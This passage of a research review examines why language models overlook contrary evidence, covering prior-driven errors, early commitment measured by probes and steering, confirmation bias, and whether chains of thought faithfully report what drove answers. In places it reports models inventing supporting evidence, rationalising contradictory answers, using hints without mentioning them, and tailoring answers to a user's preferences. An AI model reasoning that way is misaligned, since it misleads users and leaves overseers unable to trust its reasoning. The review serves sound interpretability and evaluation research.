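Grammar can also contradict what a reader expects. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", the waiter delivers the mail, although mail carriers usually do that. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test built from 360 sentences, half plausible and half implausible, with one to six clauses nested inside each other. Models answered questions about who did what to whom and harder questions about causes and consequences.

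Plausibility had a larger effect in more deeply nested sentences. On the simplest questions about sentences with one nested clause, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking scored 99% when the sentence was plausible and 95% when it was implausible. With six nested clauses, it scored 81% and 43%. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because the model's reading of a sentence's structure becomes less reliable as the sentence gets harder to parse, and a sensible reader would then rely more on general knowledge. Psycholinguists describe human reading as often "good enough", meaning that people settle for a plausible interpretation without fully working out the structure.

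With thinking switched on, Claude scored 95% and 92% on the same simple questions at six clauses. It had enough information to work out the unlikely meaning, and a longer chain of thought let it do so. The other two models that Madhusudan and colleagues tested, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so longer reasoning doesn't always weaken prior expectations.

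Some traces show how prior expectations overrode the evidence. In one, Gemini had to say what a bicycle did in a sentence where the bicycle was the grammatical subject of "orbited". It chose "cycled around" because that made sense for a bicycle. In another, it parsed a sentence in which a teacher reads a mailman his rights, then denied that anyone in the sentence did so.

Plausibility didn't always help. When models were asked about the consequences of someone's involvement, they scored 14.8% on plausible sentences and 20.4% on implausible ones, apparently because familiar associations led them to invent consequences.

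Part of the gap between the two sets of sentences may come from awkward wording rather than plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, while the implausible ones came from swapping verbs between nouns, which produced strings such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared". A human comparison could have helped measure this effect, but the pilot had only 24 volunteers, who read one sentence each, and its results rose and fell with no clear pattern.

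### Counting legs, stripes and ears

Some of the largest effects appear in tests that use images. Researchers can edit a picture so that a familiar thing has an unfamiliar number of parts, then ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to count the parts.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a third leg to birds and a fifth to mammals, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. They averaged 17% on the edited ones, and in 76% of cases they gave the answer that would have been right for the familiar version. They scored only 2% on the edited animals.

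Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. The background had apparently helped to trigger the expected answer, although things are also easier to count in a plainer picture. Some of the tasks, such as counting the rows of a Go board, are hard for reasons unrelated to expectations.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) deal with that problem in *CounterCount* by keeping most of the counts small and pairing each altered image with a normal one. The altered images in their 554 pairs include a rabbit with four ears and a car with six wheels. The majority vote of 25 human annotators per image was right on 98.9% of normal images and 97.5% of altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones.

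The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered images. If they had simply been bad at counting, their mistakes would have been spread over more numbers. They also gave the usual count more often when the edit had removed something, such as one of four legs (64% to 67% of cases), than when it had added something (22% to 36%). An extra leg is visible in the picture, but only the low count contradicts the expectation when a leg is missing.

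Attempts to weaken the prior had much less effect here than hiding gene names did in the biology study. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the expectation must have come from the picture, not the name. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some images were digitally altered and telling them to count only what they saw. Thinking mode added 3.8 points in the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with it.

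The gains may be small because these changes did not remove the prior. As Alzahrani and colleagues note, the shape of a leg or a feather can still identify the animal after blurring. Many of the remaining errors could also have another cause. Accuracy fell from 69% for counts of two to 20% for counts of seven or more, so difficulty with counting itself plays some part.

### Whether models can report the evidence that lost

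In text, models can usually report surprising evidence when asked about it, which they couldn't do if their expectations strictly filtered it out. Before running their main test, Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models to match each formal rule to a plain description from five choices. Most models were nearly perfect, even when the rules gave familiar symbols the wrong meanings. Many of the same models then ran the programs as if the symbols had their usual meanings. Interpreting a rule in a separate question doesn't prove that a model took account of it while running a program, but it does show that the conflict with expectations didn't make the rule unreadable. Similarly, in the radiology cases, models that left out a collapsed lung under a narrow instruction reported it under an open one.

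At the end of each run, Zhang and Li's agents recorded how far the data supported their answer. On reversed data, agents that switched to the new answer reported full support in 84% of cases, compared with only 13% for agents that failed to switch. Most of the agents that failed to switch never mentioned a conflict, but their ratings suggest that they had registered some problem with the data. This fits the competition explanation much better than the filter explanation. It also shows that a model's silence about a conflict is weak evidence that it failed to detect one.

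Images are harder for the competition account to explain, because models often fail direct questions about them too. When Vo and colleagues showed models a five-legged animal and asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", most answered yes, and average accuracy across all the altered pictures was 25%. But the question suggests the expected number, so the prior could have determined this answer as it did the count. Asking the model to mark each leg before giving a total would be a more neutral test.

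Internal activations suggest that the visual evidence does reach the model. Vo and colleagues trained probes on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the rest of the model, and the probes predicted the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so these encoders can't have come from the closed models that failed the counting test. The results show that encoders of this kind preserve information about the extra leg, but not that the language part of the model uses it.

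Alzahrani and colleagues examined a later stage of processing. They report that the models' activations partly contained the evidence needed for a correct count. When the models gave the usual number, however, their attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of processing, were lower for the relevant region. Increasing those weights reduced the errors. Of these results, this is the closest to the filter that the perception explanation describes, since recognising a familiar animal seems to reduce how much of the contrary evidence the model uses. But the reduction is partial and reversible, and it happens after the image has been encoded.

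## Testing whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins

A strong prior makes one answer likely, but it doesn't determine when the model settles on that answer. According to the early-commitment explanation, the model settles at or near the start of its chain of thought, and the text that follows justifies that answer. It leaves out contrary evidence because such evidence doesn't help justify the answer. On this account, a model that has settled on walking to the car wash will write about exercise and fuel, and nothing will lead it to consider where the car is.

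An early answer explains an overlooked fact only if the later reasoning can't change it. Most experiments test only whether the answer appears early, but a model that leans towards "walk" at the start might still switch once it works out that the car has to come along.

### How to test for an early answer

The simplest test is to interrupt the model's reasoning. The tester lets the model write a full chain of thought and a final answer, then cuts the chain of thought off at intervals, such as after each sentence or each tenth of its length. After each cut, the tester adds the marker that ends the thinking and a phrase like "Therefore, the final answer is", then measures the probability of each possible answer. If those probabilities barely change between the first cut and the last, the reasoning in between probably didn't produce the answer. However, a forced answer only shows what the model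 would output if stopped there, and it may be a guess that further reasoning would soon have changed.

A probe looks for the answer in the model's activations before the model has written any reasoning. The tester runs the model on several hundred yes-or-no questions and saves the activations at the last token of the prompt. The tester then averages the activations from runs that ended in "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts one average from the other:

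w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. If new activations that point along w tend to precede a "yes", the answer was predictable before the reasoning began, though the model may not use this information.

Steering tests whether the direction affects the answer. While the model writes, the tester adds a multiple of w to its activations:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the original activation and α sets the strength and sign of the push. If a negative α turns "yes" answers into "no", the direction influences the answer. A strong enough push in any direction can garble a model's reasoning, so the tester also has to try random directions of the same length.

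### Locating the commitment point

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, define the commitment point as the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. Let p_i be the probability of the model's preferred answer when it has to answer after sentence i, with p_0 measured before any reasoning. For a chain of thought with n sentences, the commitment point is

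i* = argmax (p_i − p_{i−1}), for i from 1 to n

This invented example applies the formula to the car-wash question.

| Last sentence kept | Probability of "walk" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| 1. "The car wash is 100 metres away." | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 2. "The aim is to get the car washed." | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| 3. "Still, that is barely a minute on foot." | 0.93 | +0.38 |
| 4. "Walking also saves fuel." | 0.94 | +0.01 |
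| 5. "So walking makes more sense." | 0.95 | +0.01 |

The largest increase comes at sentence 3, so i* = 3. The last two sentences add almost nothing.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) defines the commitment point differently. For a wrong answer, it is the first checkpoint from which that answer ranks first and stays first. By that definition, the commitment point in the invented run comes before the first sentence, because "walk" led throughout. The formula finds when the model's confidence became high, while this definition finds when its leading answer stopped changing, so figures from the two studies aren't comparable.

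Pan and colleagues applied their definition to wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The model had settled on its wrong answer by the midpoint of the reasoning in 33.8% of the errors, and settled later in the rest.

Even the early commitments seem to have formed after the reasoning began. In Pan and colleagues' scores, the correct option started slightly ahead, at 0.285 to the wrong option's 0.268. The wrong option overtook it within the first quarter of the chain of thought and stayed ahead. The margins are small, but they suggest that the opening sentences caused the error, rather than an existing preference for the wrong option.

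Pan and colleagues also replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one, leaving the written reasoning unchanged. By the end of the reasoning, the real image raised the probability of the correct option by 0.074 and of the wrong option by 0.015. The image still influenced the answer, but the written reasoning outweighed it.

Commitment points vary widely between models. Scalena and colleagues tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science questions. Gemma 4 26B often reached its commitment point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Later sentences often rechecked or questioned the answer, but this had little effect on its probability.

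To test the commitment point, Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers either up to that point or after it in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered the earlier numbers and in 95% when they altered the later ones. This fits early commitment, but we would see the same result if the model had simply finished the calculation by then, because altering only the later numbers leaves the whole correct derivation intact.

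The choice of traces makes that innocent explanation more likely. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5, so the remaining traces are mostly ones in which reasoning worked. The study therefore shows that models often keep writing after they have found an answer, but it provides little evidence about the wrong answers that matter here.

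### Reading and steering the answer before any reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) probed five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families at the last token before their reasoning. The table shows how well the probes predicted the final answer on four yes-or-no tasks, and the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned first. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the probe ranks every "yes" run above every "no" run.

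| Task | AUC across models | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the social behaviour acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 |
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 |

The answer was almost perfectly predictable on tasks where reasoning hardly changed accuracy, and least predictable on logic problems, where the models had to work it out. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers.

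Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering in random directions, especially in the larger models. The steered runs show how a model can reason towards a fixed conclusion. In one, the model had judged a sports statement correctly before steering, but when steered towards "yes" it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*. They use *non-entailment* for runs that state true premises but draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. On the car-wash question, non-entailment would mean stating that the car has to be there and still recommending walking.

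These experiments don't show that the model's state before the reasoning fixes the answer. Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token it generated, so they changed the reasoning as it unfolded and not just its starting point. A stricter test would change the activations only at the last prompt token. In a reasoning model, steering rarely flipped the answer, whether along the probe's direction or a random one.

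Their own data also show that an early answer can change. When they replaced the chain of thought with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, although the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the reasoning, it predicted the final answer separately from a probe, a forced answer and a *monitor*, a second model that read only the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

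The monitor had to reply "N/A" unless the text indicated a conclusion, so its answers were bound to come somewhat late. The difference between the two sets of questions is more informative, because the monitor followed the same rule on both. It suggests that models settle on an answer early when they can answer from memory, and a familiar puzzle with one altered detail can look like a question they can answer that way.

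Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe detected a large shift in the favoured answer. When a model's written reasoning reports a change of answer, the favoured answer has often shifted too, though not reliably at the same moment.

#### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe in the middle of the reasoning may detect the word the model is about to write rather than its eventual answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on puzzles whose solutions name several candidates. They took activations from Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, in runs where it had not yet named the right one but would eventually choose it. In 96.6% of cases, one probe correctly identified the candidate about to be named, while another identified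 the eventual answer in only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

Han and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on exam questions, where probes could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two studies, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The objection is also weaker against probes at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write reasoning and not an answer. On the puzzles, though, a probe at that position predicted the final answer no better than chance.

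Some decisions form only at the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to act or abstain. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes did no better than a text-only baseline, scoring 0.64 to 0.68 on the same scale as the AUC above. At the end of the reasoning, the score rose to 0.976.

### The car-wash runs

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) applied these methods to the car-wash question using Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Jo tested five versions of the system prompt, running each 21 times with thinking on and 21 times with it off. Of the 210 runs, 194 recommended walking, 10 correctly recommended driving, and 6 gave no clear recommendation. Nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking on, so long reasoning corrected the answer in a few runs, but the error rate remained at 85% or more under every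 prompt.

An early version of the experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit because its 1,024-token limit ended many thinking runs before they reached an answer, which lowered the count of wrong answers. The apparent benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens.

Jo looked for the answer in the activations using an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Jo asked it "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" at several points in 22 runs. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that recommended walking and 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. On activations from unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" in only 4 of 23 usable replies. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

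That account fits the behaviour, but the oracle is unreliable. When its input included the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when asked this question, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model was going to give. In the runs that recommended driving, it identified the answer in only 3 of 6, even though the word was in its input. It may have been detecting that the text was about a short trip on foot rather than what the model had decided.

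Jo checked for a simpler version of this problem and found that the readings didn't just repeat words from the activations' own position. But unrelated prompts about recipes or philosophy are a weak control. The gift-card errand would be better because it keeps the car wash and the distance but makes walking a sensible answer. If the oracle reads "walk" equally often for both errands, even in runs that end differently, it is probably detecting the topic.

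It is also unclear when the lean towards walking forms. The oracle's output was "walk" in 6 of the 16 walking runs at the start of the response and in 10 just before the recommendation, though the increase isn't statistically significant. So the study provides some evidence that there is a lean towards walking before the model states its answer, but not that this lean was settled before the reasoning began.

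### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

If early commitment causes models to overlook evidence, they should leave out more of it in chains of thought where they are confident from the start. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested this with two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They interrupted each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, made the model answer at each point, and recorded how often these answers matched the final one. They classed a run as prematurely confident if the Spearman correlation between this agreement and the position in the text was below 0.4. The correlation is 1 if agreement rises at every step.

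A separate model checked each chain of thought for flaws. The table shows the average number per response.

| Questions | Prematurely confident | Gradually confident |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Law school admission (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Stories requiring several steps (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large for common-sense questions and small for science and stories. It persisted when Gai and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so it doesn't arise merely because wrong answers tend to have bad reasoning. "Ignored evidence", a flaw in which the reasoning overlooks strong evidence for another answer, was 4.5 times as common in prematurely confident responses to the LSAT questions. This is the study's most direct measure of overlooked evidence, but it covers only one of the four sets.

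The correlation is a rough measure of commitment. A run that starts at 95% agreement and climbs steadily to 100% counts as gradual, while one that wavers around 30% until the last step can count as premature. The labels for individual flaws also need checking. In the paper's main example, the question is which idea James might *not* like. The model writes that he would probably favour option D and then answers A. Gai and colleagues treat this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but if James would like D, that is a good reason not to choose it.

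Training provides a more direct view of answers that come first. During reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, one version of a small Qwen model stopped writing any reasoning and gave only the final equation. When Gai and colleagues told it to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems and produced 169 flaws. A version that had kept reasoning throughout training solved 98 and produced two. The explanations were evidently a poor account of how the model reached its answers, though it may also have been out of practice at writing them. (Gai and colleagues went on to train models against early confidence, which belongs with the remedies.)

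*TuringSpace* (2026) examines failures on interactive CAPTCHAs, visual puzzles meant to tell people from software. In 68% of the failed attempts it studied, the wrong belief that caused the failure, such as a misreading of the screen, appeared within the first two steps. By then, the median attempt had used 18% of its thinking tokens. Models sometimes worked out the correct solution, then returned to their first belief and invented evidence to support it. Because the analysis covers only failures, it can't show how many wrong first beliefs the models later corrected.

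An experiment on grid puzzles shows that committing to a wrong path can cause failure, not just accompany it. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) inserted such a commitment into partial correct solutions, and accuracy dropped by about 11 percentage points on two types of puzzle. These puzzles have no familiar answer to fall back on, so a wrong path can lower accuracy even without a strong prior favoring it.

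### Confirmation bias in written reasoning

In people, confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for it in three small models, using the probabilities the models assign to each option without reasoning as a stand-in for belief. They measure the strength of a belief by normalised entropy:

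H = −(1 / log n) × Σ P(A_i) log P(A_i)

where n is the number of options and P(A_i) is the probability of option i. A lower H means a stronger belief. For two options, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give H = 0.29, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97.

On common-sense questions, Mistral-7B wrote shorter reasoning when its initial belief was strong. The reasoning contained more support for its answer and less about why the other options were wrong, and the model was more likely to keep its initial answer. Answers that were confidently wrong at the start mostly stayed wrong. We would expect this if a strong prior shapes the argument, which could explain why the reasoning leaves out contrary evidence. The evidence is correlational, though, and a model may also write less about a question because there is less to say.

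#### Grading a flawed solution with the right answer

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Some had their steps shuffled or a step removed, some relied on a premise not given in the question, and others were circular. The flaw is the decisive evidence, but the correct answer gives the model a reason to expect a sound solution.

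The nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but many gave the flawed solutions full marks. GPT-5 detected 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best model, detected 83.4%. In a separate study, 195 people detected 74.5% of the flaws and solved 80.8% of the problems, but they were close to chance at spotting a missing step. The comparison slightly favors the people because they saw only school-level problems, while the models' scores include harder ones.

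The models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. When they noticed something odd, they sometimes excused it. GPT-6 Astra attributed an equation to one circular solution that didn't contain it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the correct answer caused this leniency by replacing its activations with those for a wrong answer, leaving the flawed steps unchanged. This changed 52% to 86% of verdicts from valid to invalid in four open-weight models. That alone doesn't prove bias, because a solution with a wrong answer should be judged invalid. The stronger evidence is that the models also stopped generating excuses for the same flawed steps, although another model labeled the excuses, and its labels matched human annotation only 74% of the time.

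When GPT-OSS-20B accepted flawed solutions, it seems to have reached that verdict through its reasoning rather than beforehand. A probe for whether the model treated a solution as valid started near 0.5 for these solutions and rose above 0.8 as the model reasoned.

#### Holding on to a hypothesis

*DERELAB* (2026) tests conclusions that new information can overturn, and finds significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Models could correctly label an update as weakening a conclusion and still keep that conclusion, so the failure came in revising the answer, after the evidence had been interpreted correctly. Turning on thinking almost eliminated the bias in Qwen3-32B. In the car-wash runs, thinking helped Qwen3-8B very little, perhaps because that task requires the model to derive the decisive fact instead of responding to a stated update.

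Agents can also miss contrary evidence because they never look for it. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and receiving feedback. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess instead of ones that might refute it. Evidence the model never sees doesn't count as overlooked here, but the final transcript can look much the same. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by logging which documents an agent opens. In one case it illustrates, an agent given a wrong hypothesis and an agent given none both opened the counter-evidence but reached different answers.

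*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) measures how stable an agent's behaviour is across repeated runs, not whether the agent ignores evidence against its first hypothesis. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for information. They compared the model's activations across runs at the fourth step and found that more similar activations went with less variation in the number of steps taken (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this relationship arose because the runs had retrieved the same documents, and it disappeared on hard questions. Activation scores were similar for questions the agent consistently got right and those it consistently got wrong. Mehta and Datta say they never directly observed an agent rejecting a correction.

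Models don't always keep a hypothesis they are given, even when the evidence supports it. In the probe where Gogleva and colleagues assigned one, DeepSeek V3 kept it in only 74% of the cases where the evidence supported it.

### How often reasoning overturns the first answer

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured how often a model keeps its early answer. They asked Qwen3-8B to answer directly, then asked it again with full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the model repeated it 26% of the time on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, 36% on DetectBench, which asks for reasoning from clues in a text, and 62% on the MuSR stories. Most wrong answers on MMLU-Pro and DetectBench changed, though not always to the right answer. The MuSR figure is partly due to chance, because those questions have fewer options.

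Shen and Yao also found evidence against the idea that the first answer has a special influence. When the model's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final one, they asked it to choose between the two without saying which was which. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time and almost never chose the earlier one when that was correct.

*The First Impression Problem* reports that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question, and that they reflect at excessive length when their reasoning conflicts with it. If the guess had already decided the outcome, this conflict wouldn't prolong the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues also found traces in which the model held one or more confident guesses and then abandoned them. These traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer.

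A tester should therefore measure the probability of the answer throughout the chain of thought, not only at the start. Two runs may both start with an 80% probability of answering "walk". If the probability stays at 80% in only one of them after the reasoning states where the car has to be, only that run shows the kind of commitment that could override the evidence.

### A rival to the prior or the route by which it acts

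Both explanations rest on the same measurement at the start of the reasoning. Wan and colleagues treat the probability of an answer before any reasoning as the model's prior, while Gai and colleagues treat agreement with the final answer at that point as a sign of premature confidence. A high value can't distinguish the two explanations, because they differ only in what they predict about the rest of the chain of thought.

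A prior can override the evidence without early commitment. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 decoded the letters of a nonsense string correctly and then changed them into a word at the last step. Commitment can also arise without a strong prior, as in the grid puzzles and in the image questions where the correct option was the most likely at first. In familiar questions, the prior probably makes the model favor an answer early, and the text it then generates strengthens that preference. If so, early commitment is one way a prior affects the answer rather than a competing explanation.

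Hiding the gene names in the biology study weakened the prior and made agents much more likely to follow reversed data, but Zhang and Li didn't track when the agents settled on an answer. Repeating the experiment and interrupting the agents along the way would show whether those that ignored the data had settled on an answer before they looked at it or only when they wrote their conclusion.

A tester could separate the effect of timing from the strength of the prior by inserting the same sentence at different points in matched runs. For example, the car-wash runs could all start with the model giving "walk" a probability of 80%. In one group, the tester adds "The car has to be at the car wash" after the first sentence, and in a second group, just after the commitment point. In a third group, the sentence comes as late as in the second, but neutral text of the same length replaces the model's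 reasoning. If only the strength of the prior matters, the sentence should change the answer about equally often in all three groups. If it changes the answer when added early or after neutral text, but not after the commitment point, the model's own argument has made the answer harder to correct.

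## Telling overlooked evidence from evidence that was used or noticed but not written down

When a chain of thought leaves out the decisive evidence, that evidence may have had no effect on the answer, or it may have changed the answer without being mentioned. The invented trace containing "Driving suits this errand better" never mentions where the car has to be, yet that fact may be why the model chose driving. Research on *faithfulness*, meaning how well written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, has mostly looked for unmentioned influences, so it gives some idea of how much a tester can infer from an omission.

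### What changing the evidence reveals

To find out whether unmentioned evidence had an effect, the tester runs the question many times with the evidence and many times without it. For the car-wash question, the effect of the errand is

effect = P("walk" | gift card) − P("walk" | wash)

Suppose three models never write that the car has to be at the car wash, and give these invented results.

| Model | "Walk" for the gift card | "Walk" for the wash | Effect (points) |
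|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| C | 100% | 5% | 95 |

The errand makes no difference to model A and nearly always decides model C's answer. Model B is harder to classify. The errand influences B somewhat, but usually not enough to change its answer, and a transcript in which B recommends walking looks just like one from A. The table of four outcomes sorts individual answers, so it misses these partial effects.

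Small effects also take many runs to detect. With 20 runs of each version, a drop from 20 "walk" answers to 16 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.11), but the same proportions over 200 runs would be convincing. Reading a trace more closely can't replace the extra runs, as Zhang and Li's proof about single transcripts shows.

Rerunning the question also can't show whether model A registered the errand.

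### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

Hint experiments show the opposite of overlooked evidence, because the chain of thought leaves out something that did influence the answer. Turpin and colleagues popularized the method in 2023. In one version, the right option in every worked example in the prompt was (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions and generated explanations that supported the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem in reasoning models. The hints a model used appeared in its chain of thought 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

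These rates depend on knowing that the model used the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how Anthropic judged this in a related test. The researchers took the roughly 26% of multiple-choice questions that Claude had got wrong and added a clue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A). If Claude then answered correctly, they assumed that it had used the clue. But a model can also guess the right option or solve the question on a second attempt. Those answers would be counted as unacknowledged uses of the clue, even though the model hadn't used it.

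Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead used two versions of each question, such as whether a pillow or a desk is closer to the camera. An irrelevant cue favours the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other. The cue might be a written hint, asterisks around an option, the order of the options, or a thicker outline around one of the objects. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures the cue's influence. They calculated how often the model mentioned the cue using only the pairs in which it answered correctly with the helpful cue and incorrectly with the misleading one.

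Some of those pairs would have flipped anyway, because judging depth is hard and models are inconsistent. If 20 pairs in 100 flip towards the cue and 8 flip away from it, perhaps 8 of the 20 have nothing to do with the cue. A trace that doesn't mention the cue is accurate in those cases, so subtracting the reverse flips would give a better estimate of how often the cue changed the answer without being reported.

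Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned cues far more often than the other models, which effectively never did. Even so, they mentioned visual cues less often than written ones, and in text-only tests they seldom mentioned the order of the options. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that this is because an explicit hint looks reasonable to rely on. If they are right, models should be less likely to use decisive evidence without mentioning it, because such evidence is a good reason to change an answer. That remains a guess, since the cues in their experiments had no bearing on which answer was correct.

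They also found traces in which the model argues for the right answer and then gives the wrong one. In one, the model observes that a refrigerator looks smaller and more distant than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. A cue in the prompt, which the model didn't mention in its reasoning, had pushed it toward the wrong answer. Someone who saw only the trace could think that the model had mentioned the evidence but failed to use it because of a strong prior. A tester who finds such a contradiction should look for other influences in the prompt before attributing it to the model's expectations.

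### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Models can fail to mention an influence even when nobody planted it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models and a pretrained baseline 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". The correct answer is "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, but models sometimes answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time.

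One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and in the example shown its reasoning correctly placed India in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, this time reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The first answer shows that the model had the decisive fact available, but it left that fact out when the fact supported "yes".

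Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions to separate such cases from ordinary inconsistency. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points across similar questions, and the correct answer to the question with lower accuracy had to go against that lean. GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). When the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the models with low rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

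A larger thinking budget slightly raised the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 1,024 tokens, the model declined to answer some questions for lack of information, but with 64,000 it made up reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

Models often cited different facts for the two questions, such as two release dates for the same film. If the wording changed which date the model recalled, each chain of thought could accurately record how the model reached that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, because the leanings are systematic and probes can partly predict them before the reasoning starts. But as with other early answers, an early leaning doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

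A tester can use this method on the car-wash question by asking both "Should I walk or drive?" and "Should I drive or walk?". If the answer changes with the order of the options, part of the error comes from word order, which has nothing to do with the car, and this effect is unlikely to appear in any trace.

### Preferences that reach the model through a tool

Agents receive much of their evidence from emails, files and search results, not from the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source of evidence affects what models write. It gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue about which side the user favoured. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the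 model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

One judge read the reasoning and another read the answer, so neither could infer one from the other. The study uses three rates:

- **Cue-following rate (CFR):** the share of answers that match the preference.
- **Verbalised commitment rate (VCR):** among those answers, the share whose chain of thought states a decision to tailor the response.
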